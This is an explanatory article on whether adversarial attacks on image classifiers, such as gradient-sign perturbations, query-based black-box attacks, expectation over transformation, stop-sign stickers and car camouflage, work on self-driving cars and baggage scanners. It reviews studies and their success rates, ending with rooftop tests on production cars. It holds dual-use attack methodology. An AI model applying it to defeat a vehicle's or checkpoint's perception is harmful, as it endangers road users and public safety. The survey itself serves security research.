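# Do adversarial attacks on 2-D images carry over to self-driving cars and security screening?

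## What is a pixel-space adversarial example, and why might it not threaten cars and checkpoints?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that a neural network, a program that learns to label pictures from many labelled ones, originally gets right. The attacker changes the colour values of the pixels by amounts that a person hardly notices, and the network gives the altered picture a different label, often with high confidence. An attacker who edits the image file itself is carrying out a pixel-space attack. A physical attack involves changing something in the world, such as a road sign or a suitcase, that a sensor then records. Researchers have known since 2013 how to fool neural networks by editing files, but that doesn't settle whether such attacks endanger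 machines that take their own pictures.

In December 2017, a group of MIT students called LabSix tried their method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. In *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, Morris (2017) reported for Fortune that the service labelled a picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter, and a group of skiers as a dog. Morris added that the trick relied on digital changes to 2-D images, while a self-driving car "draws on much richer, less easily manipulated visual data."

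This was a reporter's remark, with no experiment behind it. It also covers cars only. The article lists automated security screening among the technologies that might be vulnerable, and gives no reason to think a checkpoint any safer than a photo service. And its next sentence concedes that cruder attacks on real objects had worked too, such as stickers that made an AI misread traffic signs. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, had covered those stickers in September, and noted that the researchers had trained their own network and expected the attack most likely to fail "as-is on existing self-driving cars." (UC Irvine (2025) has since announced sticker tests on the sign recognition of consumer vehicles.)

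The students were more worried. In Vice's *‘We Should Be Worried’ This Computer Thought a Turtle Was a Gun*, Anish Athalye, a doctoral student in the group, suggested that someone could alter a 15 mph sign so that a car reads 75, or prepare a suitcase so that an AI scanner passes it as safe. In Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, he speculated about a car that ignores a stop sign and a bomb disguised in the X-ray image of a bag. MIT CSAIL's announcement of the Cloud Vision attack, *Fooling Google's image-recognition AI 1000x faster*, also mentioned airport security lines and self-driving cars.

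But the students hedged their warnings. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, about an earlier project in which a toy turtle passed for a rifle, said that there was no evidence of anyone using such tricks and that X-ray imaging would make it extremely difficult to disguise a bomb. Athalye conceded to Vanian (2017), in *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, that the talk of airport scanners and security cameras was speculation. Logan Engstrom, another member of the team, told IEEE Spectrum that there had been no notable incidents yet. So in 2017 both the reassurance and the warnings were extrapolated from image classifiers to cars and scanners that the students had not tested.

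### Why tiny changes add up

The standard explanation comes from three Google researchers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the cost J, a number that measures how wrong a network with internal settings θ is about an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient of J with respect to x shows, pixel by pixel, whether a slightly higher value would make the answer worse or better. Their fast gradient sign method adds this change to the image:

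η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction does more harm.

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, then adds the results. It labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. A photo of a stop sign scores +1. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −1, so the classifier no longer labels the photo a stop sign. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by about 0.02, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

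In general, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On a truly linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with an ε of 0.25. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. With GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change an image's label. That is about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

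If by "richer" Morris means only that a car's cameras deliver more pixels, the formula implies that the extra pixels may help the attacker, who has more small changes to add up. Richer data protect the car when the attacker can't alter the additional measurements.

### What the attacker has to know

Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks white-box if they assume full knowledge of the system, and black-box if they assume little or no knowledge beyond, perhaps, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) calls the white-box assumption "rarely applicable" to real-world machine-learning systems, and includes the group's own turtle among the attacks that had relied on it.

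An attacker who can't see the target model's internals can build the attack on a surrogate model, a public or home-made network that does a similar job, and hope that it also fools the target. When an attack fools both models, this is called model transfer. It happens because networks trained separately on similar data often make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found shared mistakes even between networks with different designs and training sets. The attacker can also query the target many times and infer the gradient from its outputs, as the students did to attack Cloud Vision.

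### How the Cloud Vision attack worked

The obvious way to infer a gradient is to nudge one pixel value at a time and watch the score. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, with one nudge up and one down for each value, that takes 536,406 queries for a single estimate, and an attack needs many estimates. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, disturbed all the pixels at once. They added a random noise pattern to the image, then subtracted the same pattern, and queried the model on both versions. If adding the pattern raised the score of the label they wanted and subtracting it lowered the score, the pattern pointed in a useful direction. An average over n such patterns δᵢ, each weighted by the score F that it produced, approximates the gradient:

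∇F(x) ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

Here σ sets the noise strength. The attack then takes a small step along the estimate, keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, and repeats.

For the gun photo, the students lowered the highest score among all gun-like labels, with ε at 0.1, without aiming for "helicopter" or any other particular wrong label. The skiers were harder because the students wanted a specific label, "dog." Cloud Vision returned only a short list of labels with scores of unclear meaning, and "dog" was not on the list for the skiing picture, so there was no "dog" score to raise. The students therefore started from a photograph of a dog. The program moved that photograph as close to the skiing picture as it could while keeping "dog" on the list, then raised the "dog" score, and repeated these steps until a person would see skiers. Cloud Vision scored the result 91% for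 "dog" but still gave 84% for "snow" and 67% for "winter," so the attack had changed the label for the main object and left those for much of the scene alone.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the paper, reports how many more queries an attack needs when the target returns less information. The tests used InceptionV3, a public research network, and 1,000 images (100 for the hardest setting), each with a random wrong label as the attack's goal. The last column converts queries to dollars using the paper's quoted price for Clarifai, another commercial service, of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

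| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

For comparison, they cite an earlier model-transfer attack on Clarifai that needed no queries, though only 18% of its images aimed at a specific wrong label succeeded. Query attacks now need far fewer queries than they did then, and NIST puts the typical number for recent ones below 1,000. Keeping a model secret is therefore a weak defence if strangers can query it freely.

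### What the sensors record

A camera records how much red, green and blue light reaches each point of a chip, but it does not measure distance. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, without ordinary colour. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching and works better in fog and rain. Self-driving cars may combine several of these sensors, according to the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. A baggage scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam the bag's contents absorb. Absorption depends on thickness, density and material, so a thin coat of paint makes almost no difference.

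All of these measurements reach a neural network as arrays of numbers, and NIST counts LiDAR data as a kind of image, so the mathematics of the attack is much the same for each. The sensors differ in what an attacker must physically do to change those numbers by the right amounts.

### Five reasons the attack might fail

Morris's sentence combines several reasons for doubt, some of which other people had explained more fully. These reasons amount to five claims, each of which an experiment can test.

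1. The attacker cannot edit the file. A customer of Cloud Vision uploads whatever pixels he likes. In a car the picture goes from the camera to the computer, and in a baggage scanner it forms inside the machine, so an outsider can change only the sign or the bag. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that standard attacks need "complete control over direct input to the classifier," which many real systems do not allow.

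2. The view keeps changing. LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) shows a cat that a network labels guacamole. Rotate the picture slightly and the label goes back to tabby cat. A camera on a moving car records a sign at many sizes and angles, in whatever light there is, and adds noise of its own.

3. The model is secret. A car does not offer strangers a web page where they can submit 50,000 pictures and read off the scores, and neither does a checkpoint. This is less secure for cars than it sounds. The 2017 paper by Ilyas and colleagues suggests taking a car apart, feeding signals into its network and measuring what comes out. Getting hold of an airport scanner is presumably harder.

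4. One misreading is not yet a wrong action. Fooling the recognition model is a component-level success; changing what the vehicle or the checkpoint does is a system-level success. Tarek El-Gaaly, a scientist at the self-driving startup Voyage whom Autoblog (2017) quoted, argued that a car could use context such as its location to catch a misread sign, and would know not to drive at highway speed in a city. At a checkpoint, a human officer may look at the same image.

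5. Other sensors disagree with the camera. El-Gaaly made this point as well: with several cameras and a LiDAR, engineers can build in failsafes. Combining the data of several sensors into one account of the surroundings is called sensor fusion. It should help most when the attacker wants to hide a solid object, since stickers do not stop a laser pulse from bouncing back. It should help less with a speed limit, because a LiDAR can confirm that there is a plate on a pole but is poorly suited to reading the number on it.

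The claim can hold even if each of these obstacles can be overcome. Its strongest version is that an attacker has to get past all of them with the same object, and that getting past one makes the next harder. The students' own figures support this. In the 2017 paper, Ilyas and colleagues also built black-box examples that kept working when they rotated the image by up to 30 degrees either way. These took 3.78 million queries on average, about 150 times the 24,780 needed for an image that stays still. The ratio is rough, because they made only ten of these examples and allowed larger pixel changes. Still, rotation is only one of the ways a view changes, and the network they attacked gave out all its probabilities and had no second sensor to check its results against. The students could also fail thousands of times at no risk, whereas a smuggler whose disguise fails at the airport may well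 be arrested.

If cars and checkpoints are safe from these attacks, it is because of what surrounds the recognition model, since the networks themselves remain vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network on altered images along with clean ones, and its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later researchers developed the idea much further, but the added resistance usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and NIST still describes building a model that is both accurate and resistant as an open problem.

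The argument also has a different weakness in each setting. A baggage scanner controls its own distance and lighting, which spares an attacker much of the difficulty a moving camera creates, and it may have no other type of sensor to check the X-ray against. On the road, a doctored sign stays in place as many cars pass, so it can fail to fool most of them and still cause an accident.

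## Does an altered image still fool a moving camera?

Researchers began testing this more than a year before Morris's article. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and ran the photos through Inception v3, the public network that the MIT students later attacked too. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and pointed it roughly straight at the page. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to find the pictures, correct the perspective and crop each one to its original shape, so the network never received a picture that was too small, off-centre or seen from the side.

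To measure how much of an attack printing undoes, they defined the destruction rate. Take all the images that the network labels correctly when they are clean and wrongly when they are altered. The destruction rate d is the share of these that the network gets right again once someone has printed and photographed them:

d = (right when clean, wrong when altered, right again in the photo) / (right when clean, wrong when altered)

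If an attack fools the network on 50 image files, but the network correctly labels photos of 10 of them, the destruction rate is 20%. A lower rate is better for the attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks, each made with full knowledge of the network. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one large step. The second attack repeats that method in many small steps. The third also takes small steps, but towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The figures below are for random images and pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

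| Attack | Correct labels, altered files | Correct labels, photos of altered prints | Correct labels, photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Small steps to least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst on printed images. Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that small-step methods make subtle changes that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb, while the cruder pattern from a single large step survives. Further tests on image files fit this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples from the first two attacks, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the examples from small-step attacks.

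None of the three attacks accounted for the camera, so the researchers treated the success rates as a minimum that a better-prepared attacker could exceed.

### The case for not worrying

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that viewing an image from a car differs enough from holding a phone in front of a page to remove most of the danger. They took 180 photos of stop signs from a car and used them to attack YOLO, a public object detector, and a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained themselves. A classifier gives a picture a single label, whereas a detector has to find every object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it.

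They used 100 of the photos to attack the detector and 30 to attack the classifier. They cropped each photo to the sign and made three altered versions, one with the fast method, one with repeated small steps, and one with L-BFGS, an older method that looks for a small change that still fools the model. Then they printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The sheets are much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to several metres on a road. They allowed large pixel changes, up to 51 out of 255 with the fast method, to give the attacks a better chance.

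| Pattern built against | Version | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Small steps | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | Clean | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
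| Classifier | Small steps | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

YOLO was the detector in every row, so the lower half of the table shows how well patterns designed to fool the classifier transfer to a detector.

The small-step attack on the detector best supports Lu and colleagues' argument. It cut detections from 65% to 29% at half a metre but made almost no difference at a metre and a half. They concluded that a given pattern works only within a narrow range of distances. An approaching car passes through many distances, so it would read the sign correctly in most frames, and a simple majority vote over recent frames would give the correct reading.

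In a road test, they fixed printed signs to a real stop sign, mounted a webcam on the windshield of a Lincoln MKZ, and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO processed two frames per second. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run, it misidentified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others.

The table is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because YOLO detected only 65% of the clean signs at the shorter distance and 28% at the longer one. At the longer distance, an attack therefore had few detections to prevent. The destruction rate partly corrects for this by excluding signs that YOLO missed when they were clean, but judging by the percentages, that leaves only 28 signs at 1.5 metres in the upper half of the table and nine in the lower half. The road test had a similar problem, since YOLO recognised even the clean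 printed signs later than a real one.

One result also goes against the idea that distance protects the car. The fast attack on the classifier got stronger further away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that the patterns built against the classifier were coarser, so they were easier to see from afar. If so, each pattern has a distance at which it works best, and an attacker could look for one that works over a wider range.

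The paper acknowledges that its attack on the detector was not ideal, because it pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, when it only needed to lower the score for "stop sign". It ends with the question of whether anyone can build an example that works under most viewing conditions. If nobody can, according to the paper, adversarial examples would probably become "a curiosity with little practical impact."

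Quartz asked other specialists about the paper that month. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the printing experiment, said the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector, which fairly describes the half-metre results. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several viewing angles from the start. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois authors, drew a more cautious conclusion than his paper's title suggests. He said the study had examined the small question of whether standard attacks would work on self-driving cars, and that the correct conclusion was that "more research is needed."

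### Building the changing view into the attack

OpenAI responded to the Illinois finding within days. Anish Athalye, who was working there at the time, told Quartz that he and his colleagues had first reproduced the finding, in a sense, and then tried to break it. The resulting post, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 classified as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, which stretches a 299-pixel-wide image by about half a pixel, restored the label "tabby cat". The Illinois group was therefore right that ordinary attacks are fragile, and if anything had understated how fragile they can be.

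Athalye then changed the attack so that it resized the picture at random before each time the network classified it, and searched for pixel changes that worked across all these sizes. The new picture fooled the network at every size in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the search produced a picture that withstood those as well. This answered the question at the end of the Illinois paper for one kind of network, an image classifier, but the work did not involve a detector, a stop sign or a car.

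The method became known as expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye and colleagues write its goal as finding the altered image x′ that maximises

E[log P(y\* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

- x is the original image and x′ the version that the attacker will print.
- t is one simulated way of seeing it, such as "20% smaller, turned by ten degrees, slightly darker". The program draws t at random from a range T that the attacker chooses.
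- P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives the altered image, seen in that way, the wrong label y\* that the attacker wants. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so a view in which the attack fails badly counts heavily against a pattern.
- E is the average over all the views in T.
- d measures how different the altered and original images look under the same view, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about that difference.

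An ordinary attack is the special case in which T contains a single view. The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it samples a batch of views and adjusts the pixels using the average of their gradients.

A toy example with two viewing distances shows what the averaging does. Suppose a sign has four patches in a row. From nearby, the camera records each patch as a separate pixel. From far away, it blends patches 1 and 2 into one pixel and patches 3 and 4 into another. A classifier reports a stop sign if its score is above zero. The clean sign scores +0.3 at both distances, and the attacker may change each patch by at most 0.1.

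From nearby, the classifier multiplies the changes in the four patches by 3, −1, −3 and 1 and adds the results to the score. An attacker who considers only this view changes the patches by −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. That lowers the score from +0.3 to −0.5, so the attack succeeds. But from far away, the two changes in each blended pair cancel out, so the score stays at +0.3 and the classifier still detects a stop sign.

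In the far view, the classifier multiplies the average change in the first pair of patches by 4 and in the second pair by −4, so the weights on the individual patches are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Averaging these with the near view's weights gives 2.5, 0.5, −2.5 and −0.5. To lower the average score across both views, the attacker now changes the patches by −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1.

| Pattern | Score from nearby | Score from far away |
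|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Built for the near view only | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Built for both views | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The second pattern fools the classifier at both distances, but only narrowly at the nearer one. It is also coarser, because neighbouring patches change together. Real attacks involve a similar trade-off. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change the image more to work across a wider range of views. An attack that works on the road is therefore likely to be easier to see than one that only has to work on an image file.

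"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes expectation over transformation (EOT), a method of altering an image so that it still fools a classifier when the view changes. The paper reports a test on 1,000 photographs, each with a random wrong label as the target. Under random changes of size, angle, position and brightness, with added noise, the classifier Inception v3 gave the altered pictures the target label 96.4% of the time. But the sizes ranged only from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, while a sign appears to grow eightfold as a car approaches it from 40 metres to 5 metres.

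A later version of the paper, from October 2017, added the turtle. For a solid object, t stands for a rendering process in which a program paints a pattern onto a digital model and computes how the model looks from a random direction. The students also simulated different lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of their 3-D printer, then printed the turtle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photos of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

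| Object | Labelled as intended by the attack | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle as rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball as espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time, so this experiment avoids the Illinois paper's problem with clean signs. It is strong evidence that changes in angle or light do not protect a classifier. The evidence on distance is weaker because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object. Athalye and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee results for views outside the range the attacker chose.

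### Stickers on real signs

The stickers that Morris had reported on in September 2017 came from another group, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, who described their method in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They averaged over views much as EOT does, but doubted that simulation alone would capture everything that happens outdoors, so they added photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the changes to areas shaped like stickers or graffiti and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. To place the stickers, they first computed an attack on the whole sign and looked for the areas where the changes were concentrated.

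Researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves, with full knowledge of how both worked. Black and white stickers made the first classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary test positions, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. When a phone filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On a comparison drive past a stop sign without stickers, the classifier was correct in every sampled frame. Stickers made for the second classifier caused it to label a stop sign "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

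These results are much better than those Lu and colleagues obtained, and they come from a moving car. Some of the margins were thin, though. In one position, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers also cropped every frame to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the first classifier gave the intended wrong label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

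The Illinois group objected to the cropping in a second paper, *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*, published in October 2017. The group showed the stickered signs to two public detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both still detected stop signs. It argued that cropping a sign and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the sticker experiment had largely avoided the problem it claimed to solve. A car's detector has to find the sign itself, and it draws its boxes slightly differently from one frame to the next, which further disturbs a finely adjusted pattern.

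This was a good objection, and the sticker researchers later gave similar reasons why detectors are harder to fool. YOLO v2, a newer version of the detector, divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the "stop sign" score low in every box. As the car moves, the sign also shifts between cells, so different parts of the network process it.

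### Fooling a detector

Lu's own group soon contradicted the claim that detectors resist such attacks by making a stop sign that Faster R-CNN failed to detect, though the group said that doing so consistently took "extreme patterns". In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the sign blended into its background so much that even people had trouble seeing it.

Chen and colleagues applied EOT to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object, then labels each one. At every step, they let the detector propose regions for the altered sign under a random view, held those regions fixed, and pushed all the regions' labels towards the wrong answer simultaneously. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. They printed some signs meant to pass for a person or a sports ball and others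 meant to cause any mistake, then filmed them from a moving car. The strongly altered signs consistently fooled the detector in these drives, but the changes were easy to see.

ShapeShifter needed full access to the detector, and the choice of wrong label mattered. The researchers picked "person" and "sports ball" because these are roughly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. Other labels would have required larger changes, and the detector fails to assign some of them, such as "truck", to anything that looks small in the picture.

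That summer, the sticker researchers (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) published *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which tested a hiding attack, meant to make the detector miss the sign altogether. Their program repeatedly found the box with the highest "stop sign" score and lowered that score, with the sign at random positions and angles. It also favoured smooth patterns, because speckled ones lost their effect as the camera moved away. They used YOLO v2 to build and test two versions of the attack, a pair of rectangular stickers and a full-size printed poster that covered the sign. They then ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN to measure whether the attack carried over to another model. The figures are the share of video frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

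| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The YOLO figures weaken the case for the majority-vote defence that Lu and colleagues had proposed, because a vote over the frames gives the wrong answer when the detector is wrong on most of them. But in the outdoor attacks on Faster R-CNN, the detector was right on most frames, so a vote would probably have found the sign.

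Even the YOLO results call for some caution. The published rates count every frame without a detection as a success for the attack, and they come with no comparison rate for a clean sign filmed in the same way. Given the Illinois results, it would be useful to know how many of those frames YOLO would have missed anyway. The filming also began only 30 feet from the sign, which a car at 25 mph covers in less than a second. The attack failed at long distances, at sharp angles and in poor light, because the camera recorded only the sign's overall shape, colour and lettering. The researchers left tests with moving vehicles to later work.

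The same paper reports a first attempt at an appearing attack, in which printed stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers had spent less time on this attack, and it was more sensitive to sticker size, surroundings and camera movement.

By the end of 2018, a changing view was no longer a general protection for research classifiers or detectors. It was still unclear over what range of distances an attack holds, and whether it works on a network the attacker has not studied. UC Irvine's tests on consumer vehicles address the second question.

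### Camouflage on a model car

Later attackers have simulated the changing view in far more detail. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage pattern that covers a car's body so that detectors fail to recognise the car. They built it using images from CARLA, a driving simulator, that showed the car from all sides, at distances of 5 to 40 metres, from camera elevations of up to 50 degrees, and in four kinds of daylight. A differentiable renderer, a program that can compute how each point of the painted surface affects the final picture, let them use the detectors' gradients to adjust the pattern. The program also blanked out random parts of the pattern during optimisation, so that the attack would not depend on a few spots that might be covered.

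In May 2026, the team reported tests with a real camera. They wrapped a 1:18 scale model car in matte film printed with the pattern and recorded it from different angles and distances and in different surroundings. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence that the object was a car fell below 50%.

| Detectors attacked | Success in the simulator | Success with the scale model | Loss in percentage points |
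|---|---|---|---|
| The four used to build the pattern | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 |
| Other vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 |

(Convolutional networks and vision transformers are the two main designs for networks that process images.)

The success rate was therefore roughly ten percentage points lower on camera than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulated scenes, which did not closely match the places where they tested the model. The loss is modest compared with the destruction rates of up to 90% that Kurakin and colleagues measured for small-step attacks, although the two experiments define success differently. The simulator tests also confirm that coarse patterns survive better, since success fell by 13 to 14 points when the team removed the part of the program that keeps the pattern smooth.

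A scale model is still an easier target than a car on the road. A real car would need several square metres of film kept clean, and it would face rain, glare and motion blur at driving speed, which are absent from a model test unless the testers add them. The attack also covers most of the vehicle with a conspicuous pattern, whereas the pixel changes of 2014 were invisible. Because it hides a car from other people's detectors, it doesn't directly test whether a small sticker on a sign would work under the same conditions.

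Liu and colleagues describe EOT and differentiable rendering as relatively mature ways to handle changing views. They consider transfer between models the greater obstacle now. In their simulator tests, camouflage built on a single detector lost much of its effect on detectors of a different design, even when it used the same advanced renderer.

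## Do attacks built on public models fool the cars people buy?

Carmakers and their suppliers keep their recognition models secret, and researchers have no general method for extracting them. Researchers testing a car can see only whether a sign appears on the dashboard, without any probabilities.

That makes query attacks impractical, because each query would mean changing the sign and driving past it again. The MIT students typically needed 2.7 million queries when they could see only the top label. If each pass took three minutes, that many would take about 15 years. Even 1,000 queries would take 50 hours of driving and up to 1,000 printed signs. The realistic approach is to develop the attack on a public surrogate model and transfer it to the car's model.

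### Four cars on a rooftop

The sticker tests UC Irvine announced in 2025 were the first to try such attacks on several production cars. For these tests, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without saying which one they didn't test: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 reads only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits, and Car 2 reads both, so there were five sign-reading functions to attack.

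Wang and colleagues chose hiding attacks because these disable a sign reader most directly. They picked the three published ones that had already carried over from one research model to another in physical tests: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019; and FTE, published by Jia and colleagues in 2022. Nobody had released the code for any of them, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. Against the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (published rate 63.5%), SIB 84.5% (published rate 60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (published rate 98.8%).

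They then built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and a recent version of Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of five functions, three attacks and two surrogates, three times each. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it, which is when the driver needs each one. With unaltered signs, the cars displayed the sign correctly on all 15 passes.

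| Attack | Surrogate model | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
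| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on every pass and the other 28 never did, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes were against Car 2's stop-sign reader. The same car displayed the 25 mph sign correctly despite all six attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for different signs, but they can't check this from outside.

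One of the four cars missed a stop sign every time under two different published attacks, and only two of the four recognize stop signs at all, so the 6.67% is not the chance that a given car is vulnerable. An attacker also doesn't need every combination to work.

Transfer rates between research models were a poor guide to the results on cars. FTE had by far the highest published rate and had fooled one unidentified production car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars tested here. RP2 had the lowest rate but was one of the two attacks that worked.

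Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises because the earlier papers generally counted video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole passes. Three of the four cars also use spatial memorization, so a hiding attack on them fails if the car recognises the sign even briefly. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Car 1 showed no evidence of it and still resisted all six attacks. The group's rebuilt attacks did still transfer between research models, hiding a stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average across the six models tested.

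### How much the rooftop test can show

With only three passes, an attack that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, 0 out of 3 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The 84 failures together are much more informative. If each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations really worked on one pass in ten, and the passes were independent, the chance of seeing no success would be about 1 in 7,000. The passes weren't entirely independent, since the researchers reused the same printed signs in similar light. Wang and colleagues explain that testing 14 different signs three times each already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session.

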